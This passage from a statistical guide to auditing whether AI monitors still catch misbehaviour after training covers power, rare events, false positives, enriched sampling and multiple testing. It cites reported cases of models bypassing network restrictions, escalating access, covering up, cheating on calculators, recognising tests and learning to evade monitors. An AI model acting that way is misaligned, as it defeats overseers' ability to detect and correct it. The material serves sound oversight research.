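Suppose none of ten control runs decouples and four of ten penalised runs do. If the penalty made no difference, any four of the 20 runs would be equally likely to decouple. There are 4,845 ways to pick four runs from 20, and 210 of them use only penalised runs, so the chance of this result is 4.3%. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, which doubles the chance to 8.7%, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. If five penalised runs decoupled instead of four, the two-sided figure would be 3.3%, which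 is significant.

This calculation is Fisher's exact test. At a one-sided α of 5%, four decoupled runs out of ten would have been enough, so the auditor must write down the direction of the test beforehand. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. If every decoupling rate is initially equally plausible, a result of 0 of 10 against 4 of 10 gives a 98% probability that penalised runs decouple more often.

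Power is still poor. If the controls never decouple, the two-sided test reaches 80% power only when the penalty makes at least about 58% of runs decouple. Recording each run only as decoupled or not also discards information. If the auditor instead compares the two groups' average gaps with a one-sided test, ten runs per group are enough to detect a difference of about 1.2 times the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is 0.2 points, the detectable difference is about 0.23 points.

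Matching each penalised run with a control that shares its starting weights and order of training data can remove more of the noise. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, used such pairs to study contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. They leaked questions to a small model in several ways, five times each, and paired every run with a clean one. When they leaked only the answers, the model seemed to treat the leaked questions differently from the others, by 0.19 standard deviations, but the clean runs showed the same difference, so the leak had no detectable effect. When they leaked the full questions and answers, the difference was about one standard deviation larger than in the clean run in all five pairs. Five pairs that all differ in a direction chosen beforehand give a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031.

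### A single frontier run

A developer training its largest model will rarely repeat the run. The auditor can still estimate the gap in that model as precisely as the budget allows, and that may be enough to decide whether to release it. But the estimate does not show that the penalty caused the gap, or that another run with the same penalty would have one.

The US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely because the test questions are only a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* notes. Likewise,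 there can be strong evidence of a gap for one trained model but only weak evidence of a gap for the training method.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how much results vary between questions and within them. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, these often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but they required more assumptions. An auditor could use a mixed model to separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts. With only one training run, however, the model could not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the run, because the data don't show how much a second run would differ. Several checkpoints from the same run do not solve this, since they share most of their training history.

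Allowing for the run-to-run differences described in the last section reduces power. Suppose the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points even when no decoupling occurs. With 5,190 episodes at each checkpoint, an auditor who counts only sampling error would have a false-alarm rate of about 12% instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to bring that rate back to 5% lowers power for a gap of 0.5 points to about 55%, and even an unlimited number of episodes would raise it only to about 80%.

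The missing figure has to come from another source. Qiu's study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, is an encouraging parallel. When all 40 tasks in an evaluation came from one project, resampling that project gave 95% intervals that never contained the true score. Intervals widened using results from ten earlier systems contained it about 94% of the time, and using only three worked nearly as well.

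A developer could similarly estimate the variation between runs from earlier models or from small-scale copies of the run. This estimate would have weaker support than Qiu's result, because the earlier systems in Qiu's study had attempted the same tasks as the new one. Even then, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most of them. Qiu warns that the study does not show that a ρ estimated for one model is right for another. A developer might also rerun the last part of training several times from one checkpoint, with different random choices each time. This would measure how much the final stage varies, but it would not capture differences that arose earlier.

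If there is no good estimate of the variation between runs, the auditor can calculate how large it would have to be to account for the gap. With 10,000 episodes at each checkpoint, a gap of 0.5 points has a standard error of about 0.145 points from sampling alone. The gap stays significant at a one-sided 5% level unless the standard deviation between runs exceeds about 0.27 points. Readers can then judge whether that much variation is plausible, and small control runs may be enough to settle the question.

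### When to simulate power instead

Little official guidance covers audits like this one. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement, recommends using power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items. But it excludes the interpretation of results and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what this audit measures.

Power analysis can fail. Contamination audits face a problem similar to the oversight auditor's, since they look for a small share of affected items in a larger set. Shihab and colleagues planned their audit with the same kind of formula as the ones above. If 20% of the questions had leaked, and leaked questions scored three standard deviations higher on average, the formula would give a sample size of (2.49 / 0.6)² ≈ 17 questions.

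They then ran audits of the size the formula gave and counted the detections. In a first trial with three combinations of model and text source, power was 67%, 56% and 62% instead of the planned 80%. A larger trial kept nine combinations whose leaked and clean texts had passed a check for other differences. Power was below 80% in all nine, ranging from 1% to 74%. The formula had typically given about 60% of the number of questions needed.

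The measured strength of the signal changed little between the planning data and the audit data, so it was not the cause. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the bell curve was a poor approximation for samples of 8 to 42 questions, and that their exact test had a false-alarm rate below its nominal 5%. They did not run the experiments that would separate these causes.

The running example has a milder form of the same problem. Its 2,720 episodes contain only about 30 discordant ones, and the exact version of McNemar's test has about 77% power instead of 80%. Reaching 80% would take slightly fewer than 3,000 episodes in total. At 50,000 episodes, with about 550 discordant ones, the formula and the exact test would agree closely.

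Shihab and colleagues chose the sample size by simulation instead of by formula. They simulated many audits from the scores of questions known to be leaked or clean, applied the test they intended to use, and increased the sample until enough of the audits succeeded. They then confirmed the size on separate data. In eight of the nine combinations, this gave between 78.5% and 92% power. In the ninth, the simulation never reached its target, so the method produced no sample size. The formula had given 22 questions for that combination, which resulted in 1% power.

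An auditor of training runs can do the same with the mixed samples from the last section, which combine episodes from a control run and a deliberately degraded one:

1. Mix the episodes so that the expected gap equals the smallest gap that matters.
2. Draw an imaginary audit of the planned size, taking whole tasks or whole runs if the real audit will contain groups.
3. Apply the complete decision rule, including any recheck.
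4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the alarms. The share of alarms estimates the power to within about 2.5 percentage points.
5. Change the sample size until the power is high enough, and confirm the result on episodes that played no part in the choice.

The auditor should also run the simulation with no gap, to see whether false alarms stay within the budget. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model.

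The formula is good enough for a first estimate, and for audits with hundreds of discordant episodes and no grouping. Simulation is safer when the auditor expects only a few dozen discordant episodes, has few tasks or runs, uses an exact test, or compares raw suspicion scores that cluster at 0 and 1. But simulation reproduces only the variation in the episodes it draws from. If those come from two or three runs, the auditor should add an assumed difference between runs and repeat the simulation with a low and a high value for that difference.

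## Rare misbehaviour and imperfect monitors

In the running example, monitor A flags one episode in 200 after training. Some serious misbehaviour by frontier models is thousands of times rarer than that, so even a large batch may contain too few flags to compare. Monitors also flag harmless episodes, and when misbehaviour is rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber the correct flags.

### Power depends on the number of flags

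Suppose a monitor flags 1.0% of episodes in one batch and 0.5% in another. At a one-sided α of 5% and 80% power, the formula for separate batches gives about 3,700 episodes per batch. The two batches together should contain about 55 flags, 37 in one and 18 in the other. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the auditor needs about 37,000 episodes per batch, but the expected total is still about 55 flags.

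The number of flags stays the same because the chance error in a count of rare events is about the square root of the count. For the difference between two counts, it is about the square root of their sum. The square root of 55 is 7.4, and the expected difference of 18 or 19 flags is about 2.5 times that, which is what 80% power requires. For any two small rates p₁ and p₂,

Flags needed over both batches = 6.18 × [(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)]²

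The result depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

| Fall in the flag rate | Flags needed over both batches |
|---|---|
| By half | about 55 |
| By a quarter | about 300 |
| By a tenth | about 2,200 |

The same holds for the gap between two monitors, where the events are discordant episodes. When the starting gap is known, the auditor in the running example needs 2,720 episodes. If every rate were a tenth as large, the auditor would need about 27,200. Each sample would contain about 30 discordant episodes.

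### How rare misbehaviour is in practice

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports rates of misbehaviour from an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions to download data that would shorten its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In about 0.2% of episodes, the review tool flagged the model for escalating its access, for example by reaching a command line through an interface meant to prevent this.

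Misbehaviour during internal use was rarer still. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002% of completions, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. All the clear cases came from earlier versions of the model.

The next table shows what these rates would mean for an auditor with a monitor that never makes a mistake.

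| Behaviour | Reported rate | Episodes for a 95% chance of one case | Episodes per batch to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access escalation | 0.2% | 1,500 | 18,500 |
| Attempted network bypass | 0.05% | 6,000 | 74,000 |
| Successful network bypass | 0.01% | 30,000 | 371,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | under 0.0002% | over 1.5 million | over 18 million |
| Clear cover-up | under 0.0001% | over 3 million | over 37 million |

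The reported rates themselves come from a monitor. If the reviewing tool missed half of the bypass attempts, the true rate was 0.1%. The rates also depend on the tasks, and Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more common in settings with more opportunities for them.

Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version of a model for misalignment before releasing it for internal use. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later monitored use. Anthropic attributes this partly to the rarity of many of the worst behaviours, which means that finding them takes many transcripts. While an auditor waits to collect enough transcripts, the misbehaviour can continue.

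### When the monitor flags nothing

A batch with no flags puts an upper limit on the flag rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of no flags in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. An auditor who sees no flags in 10,000 episodes can be 95% confident that the monitor flags fewer than 0.03% of such episodes. One flag raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

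The limit applies to what the monitor flags. If the monitor catches only half of the bad episodes, no flags in 10,000 episodes means that up to 0.06% of them could be bad. If its recall has fallen to 5%, the limit is 0.6%. An auditor who doesn't know the monitor's recall after training cannot set any limit on the rate of misbehaviour.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. With 10 million independent sessions, the rule of three would put the rate of top-level alerts below 3 in 10 million. The rate of scheming could be higher, because the monitor may miss some of it. OpenAI also said that the monitor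 had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, which is some evidence of good recall, but only for misbehaviour that employees can notice.

If there are no flags after training, the drop is statistically significant only if there were enough flags before. With two batches of the same size, five flags before and none after gives a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 3.1%. Four before and none after gives 6.3%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

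### What a clean red-team test can prove

A red-team evaluation tests a model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at a rate p with the hypothesis that the rate is lower, usually p/2. The evidence is the likelihood ratio between the two, measured in bits, so each bit in favour of the lower rate doubles its odds.

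AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. If p is 1%, a clean result on all 520 provides 3.8 bits of evidence, which multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If p is 0.1%, it provides less than 0.4 bits and multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 requests 59% of the time.

Kaur concludes that a clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size is strong evidence about common harms and weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur also claims that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. Both results favour a rate lower than 1%, because a model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. At 0.1%, a single harmful answer favours the 0.1% rate over a lower one, and it carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

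Kaur also simulated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models, in line with the formula above. These figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, not on the suites' content. Neither XSTest nor SafetyBench is designed to provoke harm. The XSTest prompts check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges that putting all eight suites on one scale is a simplification.

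These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts came from 52 templates, ten from each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. If harm rates vary between templates according to a beta distribution, a standard choice that Kaur also recommends, a model with a 1% harm rate would pass every prompt 2.6% of the time instead of 0.5%. The evidence from a clean result would fall from 3.8 bits to 2.6. With 25 prompts per template, it would fall to about 1.9 bits.

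Grouping prompts into families also reduces power. With families of 25 and the same correlation, SafetyBench's 2,100 prompts would provide as much information as about 620 independent ones, and its power would drop from 59% to about 27%. However, the simulation also treats the two models' answers as independent of each other. If both models answer the same prompts, and the safer model fails only on prompts that the other also fails, a paired test would have more than 90% power with 2,100 independent prompts. Kaur's 59% could therefore be much too high or much too low. Readers can't tell which unless the evaluator reports the correlation within families and the overlap between the two models' failures.

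Reports of rare misbehaviour can easily obscure the unit of analysis. For example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses in 4 of 328 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases about half of the responses were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive individual responses, and that the rate per response cannot be calculated from the card.

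More prompts do not help if all the answers depend on one shared cause. If there is a 20% chance that a harmful model recognises the test and behaves well throughout, it has at least a 20% chance of passing however many prompts the evaluator uses, so a clean result provides at most 2.3 bits of evidence. This possibility is realistic, since Anthropic used Mythos Preview's internal activations to find evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite.

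### False positives dilute the signal

A monitor's flag rate combines genuine flags with false ones:

Flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose 0.1% of episodes are bad and training lowers a monitor's recall from 0.90 to 0.45. If the monitor has no false positives, its flag rate falls from 0.090% to 0.045%, and the auditor needs about 41,000 episodes in each batch to detect the change. If it also flags 1% of good episodes, its flag rate falls from 1.089% to 1.044%. The drop is the same size, but the false positives add so much noise that the auditor needs about 644,000 episodes per batch.

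| False-positive rate | Share of flags that are genuine before training | Episodes needed per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 41,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 47,000 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 102,000 |
| 1% | 8% | 644,000 |

The auditor in the last row needs far more than 55 flags. The two batches would contain about 13,700, of which only about 870 would be genuine. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the number of episodes needed by more than any improvement in recall could, even if it also lowered recall somewhat. With a monitor that had a 0.1% false-positive rate and whose recall fell from 0.60 to 0.30, instead of from 0.90 to 0.45, the auditor would need about 199,000 episodes per batch.

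A larger sample cannot correct for a change in the false-positive rate. If that rate rose from 1.00% to 1.045% during training, the additional false positives would almost exactly replace the lost genuine flags. The flag rate would barely change, even though the monitor now missed more than half of the misbehaviour.

Researchers at the image-sharing site Pinterest face the same problem when they estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of views involve such content and a language model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of its positive labels are false. They therefore write the model's instructions to minimise false positives while maintaining a minimum recall.

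They also describe a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which reverses the equation above:

Base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With a flag rate of 1.089%, a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. But the auditor has to know the false-positive rate very precisely. Even 10,000 labelled good episodes would leave a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points in its estimate, as large as the base rate. An estimate of 1.1% instead of 1% would make the calculated base rate negative.

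### Testing on known bad episodes

Auditors can avoid most of this noise by testing the monitor only on episodes they know to be bad. To detect a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.45, they need about a dozen bad episodes at each checkpoint by the normal approximation, or 16 with Fisher's exact test. Detecting a smaller fall, from 0.90 to 0.80, takes about 155.

A fixed set needs a dozen bad episodes, while each random batch of 41,000 needs about 41. The random batches need more because the number of bad episodes in them varies by chance, so a shortage of flags may mean only that the model misbehaved less often in that batch. In a fixed set that number doesn't vary, so each missing flag means the monitor missed a bad episode.

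Attempted network bypass occurs in 0.05% of episodes, so an auditor would have to sample about 310,000 episodes at each checkpoint to find 155 bad ones. Someone would also have to review the sample to recognise them, which would take one person over 5,000 hours at a minute per episode.

Reading only the episodes that a monitor flags is quicker but overstates recall. Suppose monitors A and B each catch half of the bad episodes, independently. Reviewers who read everything that either monitor flags will find three quarters of the bad episodes. B caught two thirds of those, so its recall will appear to be 67% instead of 50%. The error grows if training makes both monitors miss the same episodes, which is when an accurate figure matters most.

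### Enriched sampling

A better way to find bad episodes is to sample more heavily where they are likely, then correct for the uneven sampling. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to bypass restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed or when a fault kept it from finishing a task. An auditor could label a large share of the episodes with either condition and a small share of the rest.

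Suppose a simple filter marks 2,000 of 100,000 episodes as suspicious. Reviewers label 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 98,000. Each episode they label from the suspicious group then represents two episodes, and each one they label from the rest represents 98.

| Group | Episodes | Labelled | Weight | Bad episodes found | Of these, flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 40 | 36 |
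| Other | 98,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 1 | 0 |

With weights, the estimated number of bad episodes is 40 × 2 + 1 × 98 = 178, so the base rate is about 0.18%. B caught an estimated 36 × 2 = 72 of them, so its estimated recall is 72/178, or 40%. Without weights, the base rate would appear to be 41/2,000, or about 2%, and B's recall 36/41, or 88%.

This estimate is unbiased in the long run but depends heavily on one transcript. If the reviewers had found no bad episode in the second group, the estimated base rate would have been 0.08% and the recall 90%. By the rule of three, that group could still have contained up to about 290 bad episodes, more than three times as many as the suspicious group. The bad episodes that the filter misses are also likely to be the ones that matter to the audit, because a model that has learned to avoid a monitor may have learned to avoid the filter too.

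Finding more bad episodes therefore doesn't make the estimated base rate proportionately more precise. If the suspicious group contains 80 bad episodes and the other group contains 20, the sample above should include about 40 of them, compared with 2 in a random sample of 2,000. But its estimate of the base rate is only as precise as one from about 5,000 random labels. Labelling about 440 suspicious episodes and 1,560 others would find fewer than half as many bad episodes, but would give an estimate as precise as one from more than 6,000 random labels.

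Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of this method. They select each item with a probability that depends on its views and on a risk score from another model, and every item has at least a small chance of selection. Over a year of daily use, this raised the share of rule-breaking items in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with selecting by views alone.

In one simulation, researchers varied how strongly the risk score affected selection. Selecting items in proportion to views times the score, rather than views alone, narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the sample then consisted almost entirely of high-scoring items and the few others had enormous weights. When the researchers made the risk score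 much less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals became 63% wider. An auditor can therefore use a filter that training may have weakened, provided they record every selection probability and monitor the interval's width.

OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. Such a tool can supply many bad episodes, but an auditor cannot convert their number into a rate without a record of how likely each episode was to be selected.

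Importance sampling applies the same idea to the model that produces the episodes. The auditor generates transcripts from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A bad transcript that is 100 times as likely under the altered model counts as one hundredth of an episode. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mixed the next-word predictions of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a variant that had received less safety training. They estimated rates of rare harmful behaviour with a thirtieth of the attempts ordinary sampling would need.

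An oversight audit can go wrong if the two models misbehave differently. A model trained against a monitor may hide its cheating, while a variant with less safety training cheats openly. The auditor would then see many open cheats with tiny weights and few or no hidden ones.

### Elicited and planted cases

An auditor can also give the model tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour. The resulting episodes are good for testing whether a monitor still detects the behaviour but poor for estimating how often the behaviour occurs.

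Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways of forecasting misbehaviour by OpenAI models. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user messages chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other had the new model write the next reply in a random sample of real conversations. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

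Random sampling of real conversations also produced a large error. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, a form of cheating, per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. An auditor who reruns old tasks at a later checkpoint should therefore check that the tools and software behave as they did in training.

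Elicitation can provide strong evidence about a model if it distinguishes good models from bad ones. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides 3.2 bits in favour of safety, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would if the harm rate in question were 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds, its failure would provide no evidence. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, evaluators need a model they know to be dangerous, such as the deliberately degraded run described earlier. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt in response to the last answer.

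Planted cases are transcripts that the auditor writes, or has another model write, and adds to the real ones. The auditor knows exactly how many bad episodes were planted, and the audited model doesn't have to misbehave to produce them. But planted cases reflect the auditor's idea of misbehaviour, and a monitor can do much worse on the cheating that emerges in training, as Wong and colleagues' probe did. An auditor can use planted cases to check that the monitor is working, but should estimate its recall from the trained model's own episodes.

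### Combining human labels with the monitor's

Auditors usually have a few human labels and many monitor verdicts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines them to estimate the misbehaviour rate. It starts with the monitor's flag rate on all episodes and subtracts the monitor's average error, which the auditor estimates from the labelled episodes. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, PPI does not require separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate.

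Suppose a monitor flags 1.09% of 100,000 episodes. In a separate random sample of 2,000 episodes that people have labelled, it flags 22 (1.10%), but only 2 (0.10%) contain misbehaviour. The monitor therefore overstates the rate of misbehaviour by 1.00 percentage point in this sample, and the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 1.09 − 1.00 = 0.09%. If the monitor had flagged 26 of the 2,000, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been −0.11%.

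Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the variance of such estimates and prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also analyse PPI++, a refinement that multiplies the monitor's contribution by a number λ, so the estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0.

The next table applies their formulas to 2,000 human labels and 100,000 monitor verdicts, with a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 0.90. It shows how many human labels would give the same precision without the monitor.

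| Monitor's false-positive rate | PPI is worth | PPI++ with the best λ is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,100 labels | 9,700 labels |
| 0.1% | 1,800 labels | 3,400 labels |
| 1% | 200 labels | 2,200 labels |

A monitor with very few false positives makes the estimate as precise as almost five times as many human labels would alone. With a 1% false-positive rate, plain PPI is only as precise as a tenth of the human labels would be alone, because the noise from false positives far outweighs the signal from the two genuine cases. PPI++ avoids this loss by setting the monitor's weight, λ, to about 0.08, but the monitor then contributes little. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a corrected language-model judge beats human labels alone only in some ranges of accuracy.

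In practice the auditor has to estimate the best λ from the same labels, and at a base rate of 0.1%, 2,000 random labels should include only about two bad episodes. The guarantee that PPI++ does no worse than human labels alone applies to large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that PPI can do worse than classical methods when there are very few labels, and its software requires at least 15 labels. That minimum may be reasonable when about half of the answers are bad. At a base rate of 0.1%, 15 random labels have a 1.5% chance of including any bad episodes, so an auditor should instead require a minimum number of bad episodes among the labels.

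As with any measure of recall, the labelled episodes must come from the checkpoint under audit. They must also be a random sample, or be drawn with known probabilities and weighted to correct for them.

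## Testing many monitors and behaviours at once

So far the auditor has compared one trained-against score with one held-out score. Suppose instead that the auditor holds out 20 monitors and uses each to check five behaviours, such as tampering with tests and escalating access. Comparing each held-out score with the trained-against score for the same behaviour gives 100 gaps to test.

If an auditor runs 100 tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and none of the gaps is real, they should expect five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The number of tests grows faster than the number of monitors if the auditor compares every pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that K models require K(K − 1)/2 pairwise tests, so 20 monitors would require 190 for each behaviour.

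### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose the auditor tests one held-out monitor on five behaviours, with a false-alarm budget of 5%. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with the limit for each under three common corrections.

| Behaviour | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with tests | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
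| Escalating access | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Inventing facts | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Covering up mistakes | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Alarms** | 4 if uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Bonferroni divides the 5% by the number of tests, so every p-value has to be 0.01 or less. Only test tampering raises an alarm.

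Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5. If it passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05/4, then the next with 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. Here the second p-value, 0.011, passes, but the third, 0.028, is above 0.0167, so the method stops with two alarms.

Benjamini–Hochberg sets the limit for the r-th smallest p-value at r × 0.05/5 and works upwards from the bottom of the table. The two largest p-values, 0.300 and 0.045, exceed their limits of 0.050 and 0.040. The next, 0.028, is within its limit of 0.030, so it raises an alarm, as does every smaller p-value. A p-value of 0.022 for escalating access would therefore still have raised an alarm, despite exceeding its own limit of 0.020.

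Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm never raises fewer alarms than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that it makes planning easier. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false, counting an audit with no alarms as zero. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, note that this rate equals the chance of any false alarm when no effect is real and is smaller otherwise. Their procedure therefore gives the same protection as the other two if nothing has decoupled. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, but not for every kind of correlation.

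The false discovery rate is an average over many audits, so the share of false alarms in any one audit can be much higher. Obvious gaps also raise the p-value limit for doubtful ones. If 50 of 100 gaps are unmistakable, the next p-value only has to be 0.0255 or less. These drawbacks are acceptable if alarms go into a queue for investigation, but Holm is the better choice if a single alarm can halt a training run.

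### The price in episodes

With 100 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers α from 5% to 0.05% per test. The threshold rises from 1.645 to 3.291 standard errors, so the required sample grows by a factor of (3.291 + 0.842)² / (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 2.8. The next table shows the same calculation for the running example's gap of 0.5 points, with the starting gap estimated.

| Number of tests | α per test | Episodes needed at each checkpoint | Power with 5,190 episodes |
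|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5,190 | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 8,400 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 11,200 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 14,300 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 18,800 | 8% |

The number of episodes grows slowly because all the monitors can score the same ones, but the number of monitor verdicts grows much faster. An audit with 100 held-out scores for each of 14,300 episodes at each of two checkpoints needs almost 2.9 million verdicts.

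A strict α reduces power most for rare behaviours. With a known starting gap and an α of 0.05%, McNemar's exact test needs at least 11 discordant episodes to reach significance, instead of five. If there are exactly 11, the held-out monitor must have flagged all of them.

### Using the correlation between monitors

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) considers the extreme case in which tests fall into groups that always give the same result. If all 20 monitors always agreed about each behaviour, the 100 tests would amount to five. Bonferroni would then give a false-alarm rate of about 0.25% instead of the intended 5%, and the auditor would collect 14,300 episodes when 8,400 would be enough.

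Real monitors agree less than that, but their gaps are correlated even if their errors are not, because each gap uses the same trained-against score. If that score and the held-out scores have independent errors of equal size, any two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. The benefit is modest at a correlation of 0.5, as this table for 20 monitors and one behaviour shows.

| Correlation between any two gaps | Independent tests that 20 amount to | Episodes needed at each checkpoint |
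|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 11,100 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 10,200 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7,600 |
| 1 | 1 | 5,190 |

The auditor doesn't have to know the correlations in advance. The Westfall–Young method takes them from the data by shuffling:

1. Combine the episodes from before and after training, and randomly reassign the labels "before" and "after". Each episode keeps the verdicts of all its monitors.
2. Recalculate all 100 gaps, divide each by its standard error, and record the largest.
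3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Raise an alarm for every real gap, measured in the same way, that exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

Each shuffle moves whole episodes, so monitors that tend to make the same mistakes still do so in the shuffled data. The largest gap they show by chance is then smaller than it would be for independent monitors, so the threshold is lower too.

In simulations by Meinshausen and colleagues with 100 to 10,000 tests, this method had 20% to 250% more power than Holm, with the largest gains when there were many tests and high correlations. Meinshausen and colleagues also prove that no other single-threshold method can do appreciably better when there are many tests in separate correlated groups and few real effects. The guarantee for individual alarms also requires that a real gap in one monitor does not change the chance variation in the others.

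Shuffling also assumes that episodes from the two checkpoints are interchangeable if there is no gap. A real fall in misbehaviour breaks this assumption, because there are then fewer episodes on which the monitors can differ. Using equal numbers of episodes from both checkpoints keeps the resulting error small.

Shuffling episodes from one run reproduces only sampling error. To include the differences between runs, the auditor has to shuffle whole runs, and Westfall–Young then has a large advantage over Bonferroni. Five penalised runs and five control runs can be relabelled in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or 0.4%. Bonferroni's threshold for 100 tests is 0.05%, which this design can never reach. Westfall–Young's threshold stays at 5% because recording the largest gap in each shuffle already accounts for the number of tests.

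### Why agreement between monitors is weak evidence

Correlation lowers the price of extra monitors, but it also lowers their value. The design effect applies to monitors as it does to episodes. If the errors of k monitors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent monitors. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so adding monitors of the same sort eventually achieves almost nothing.

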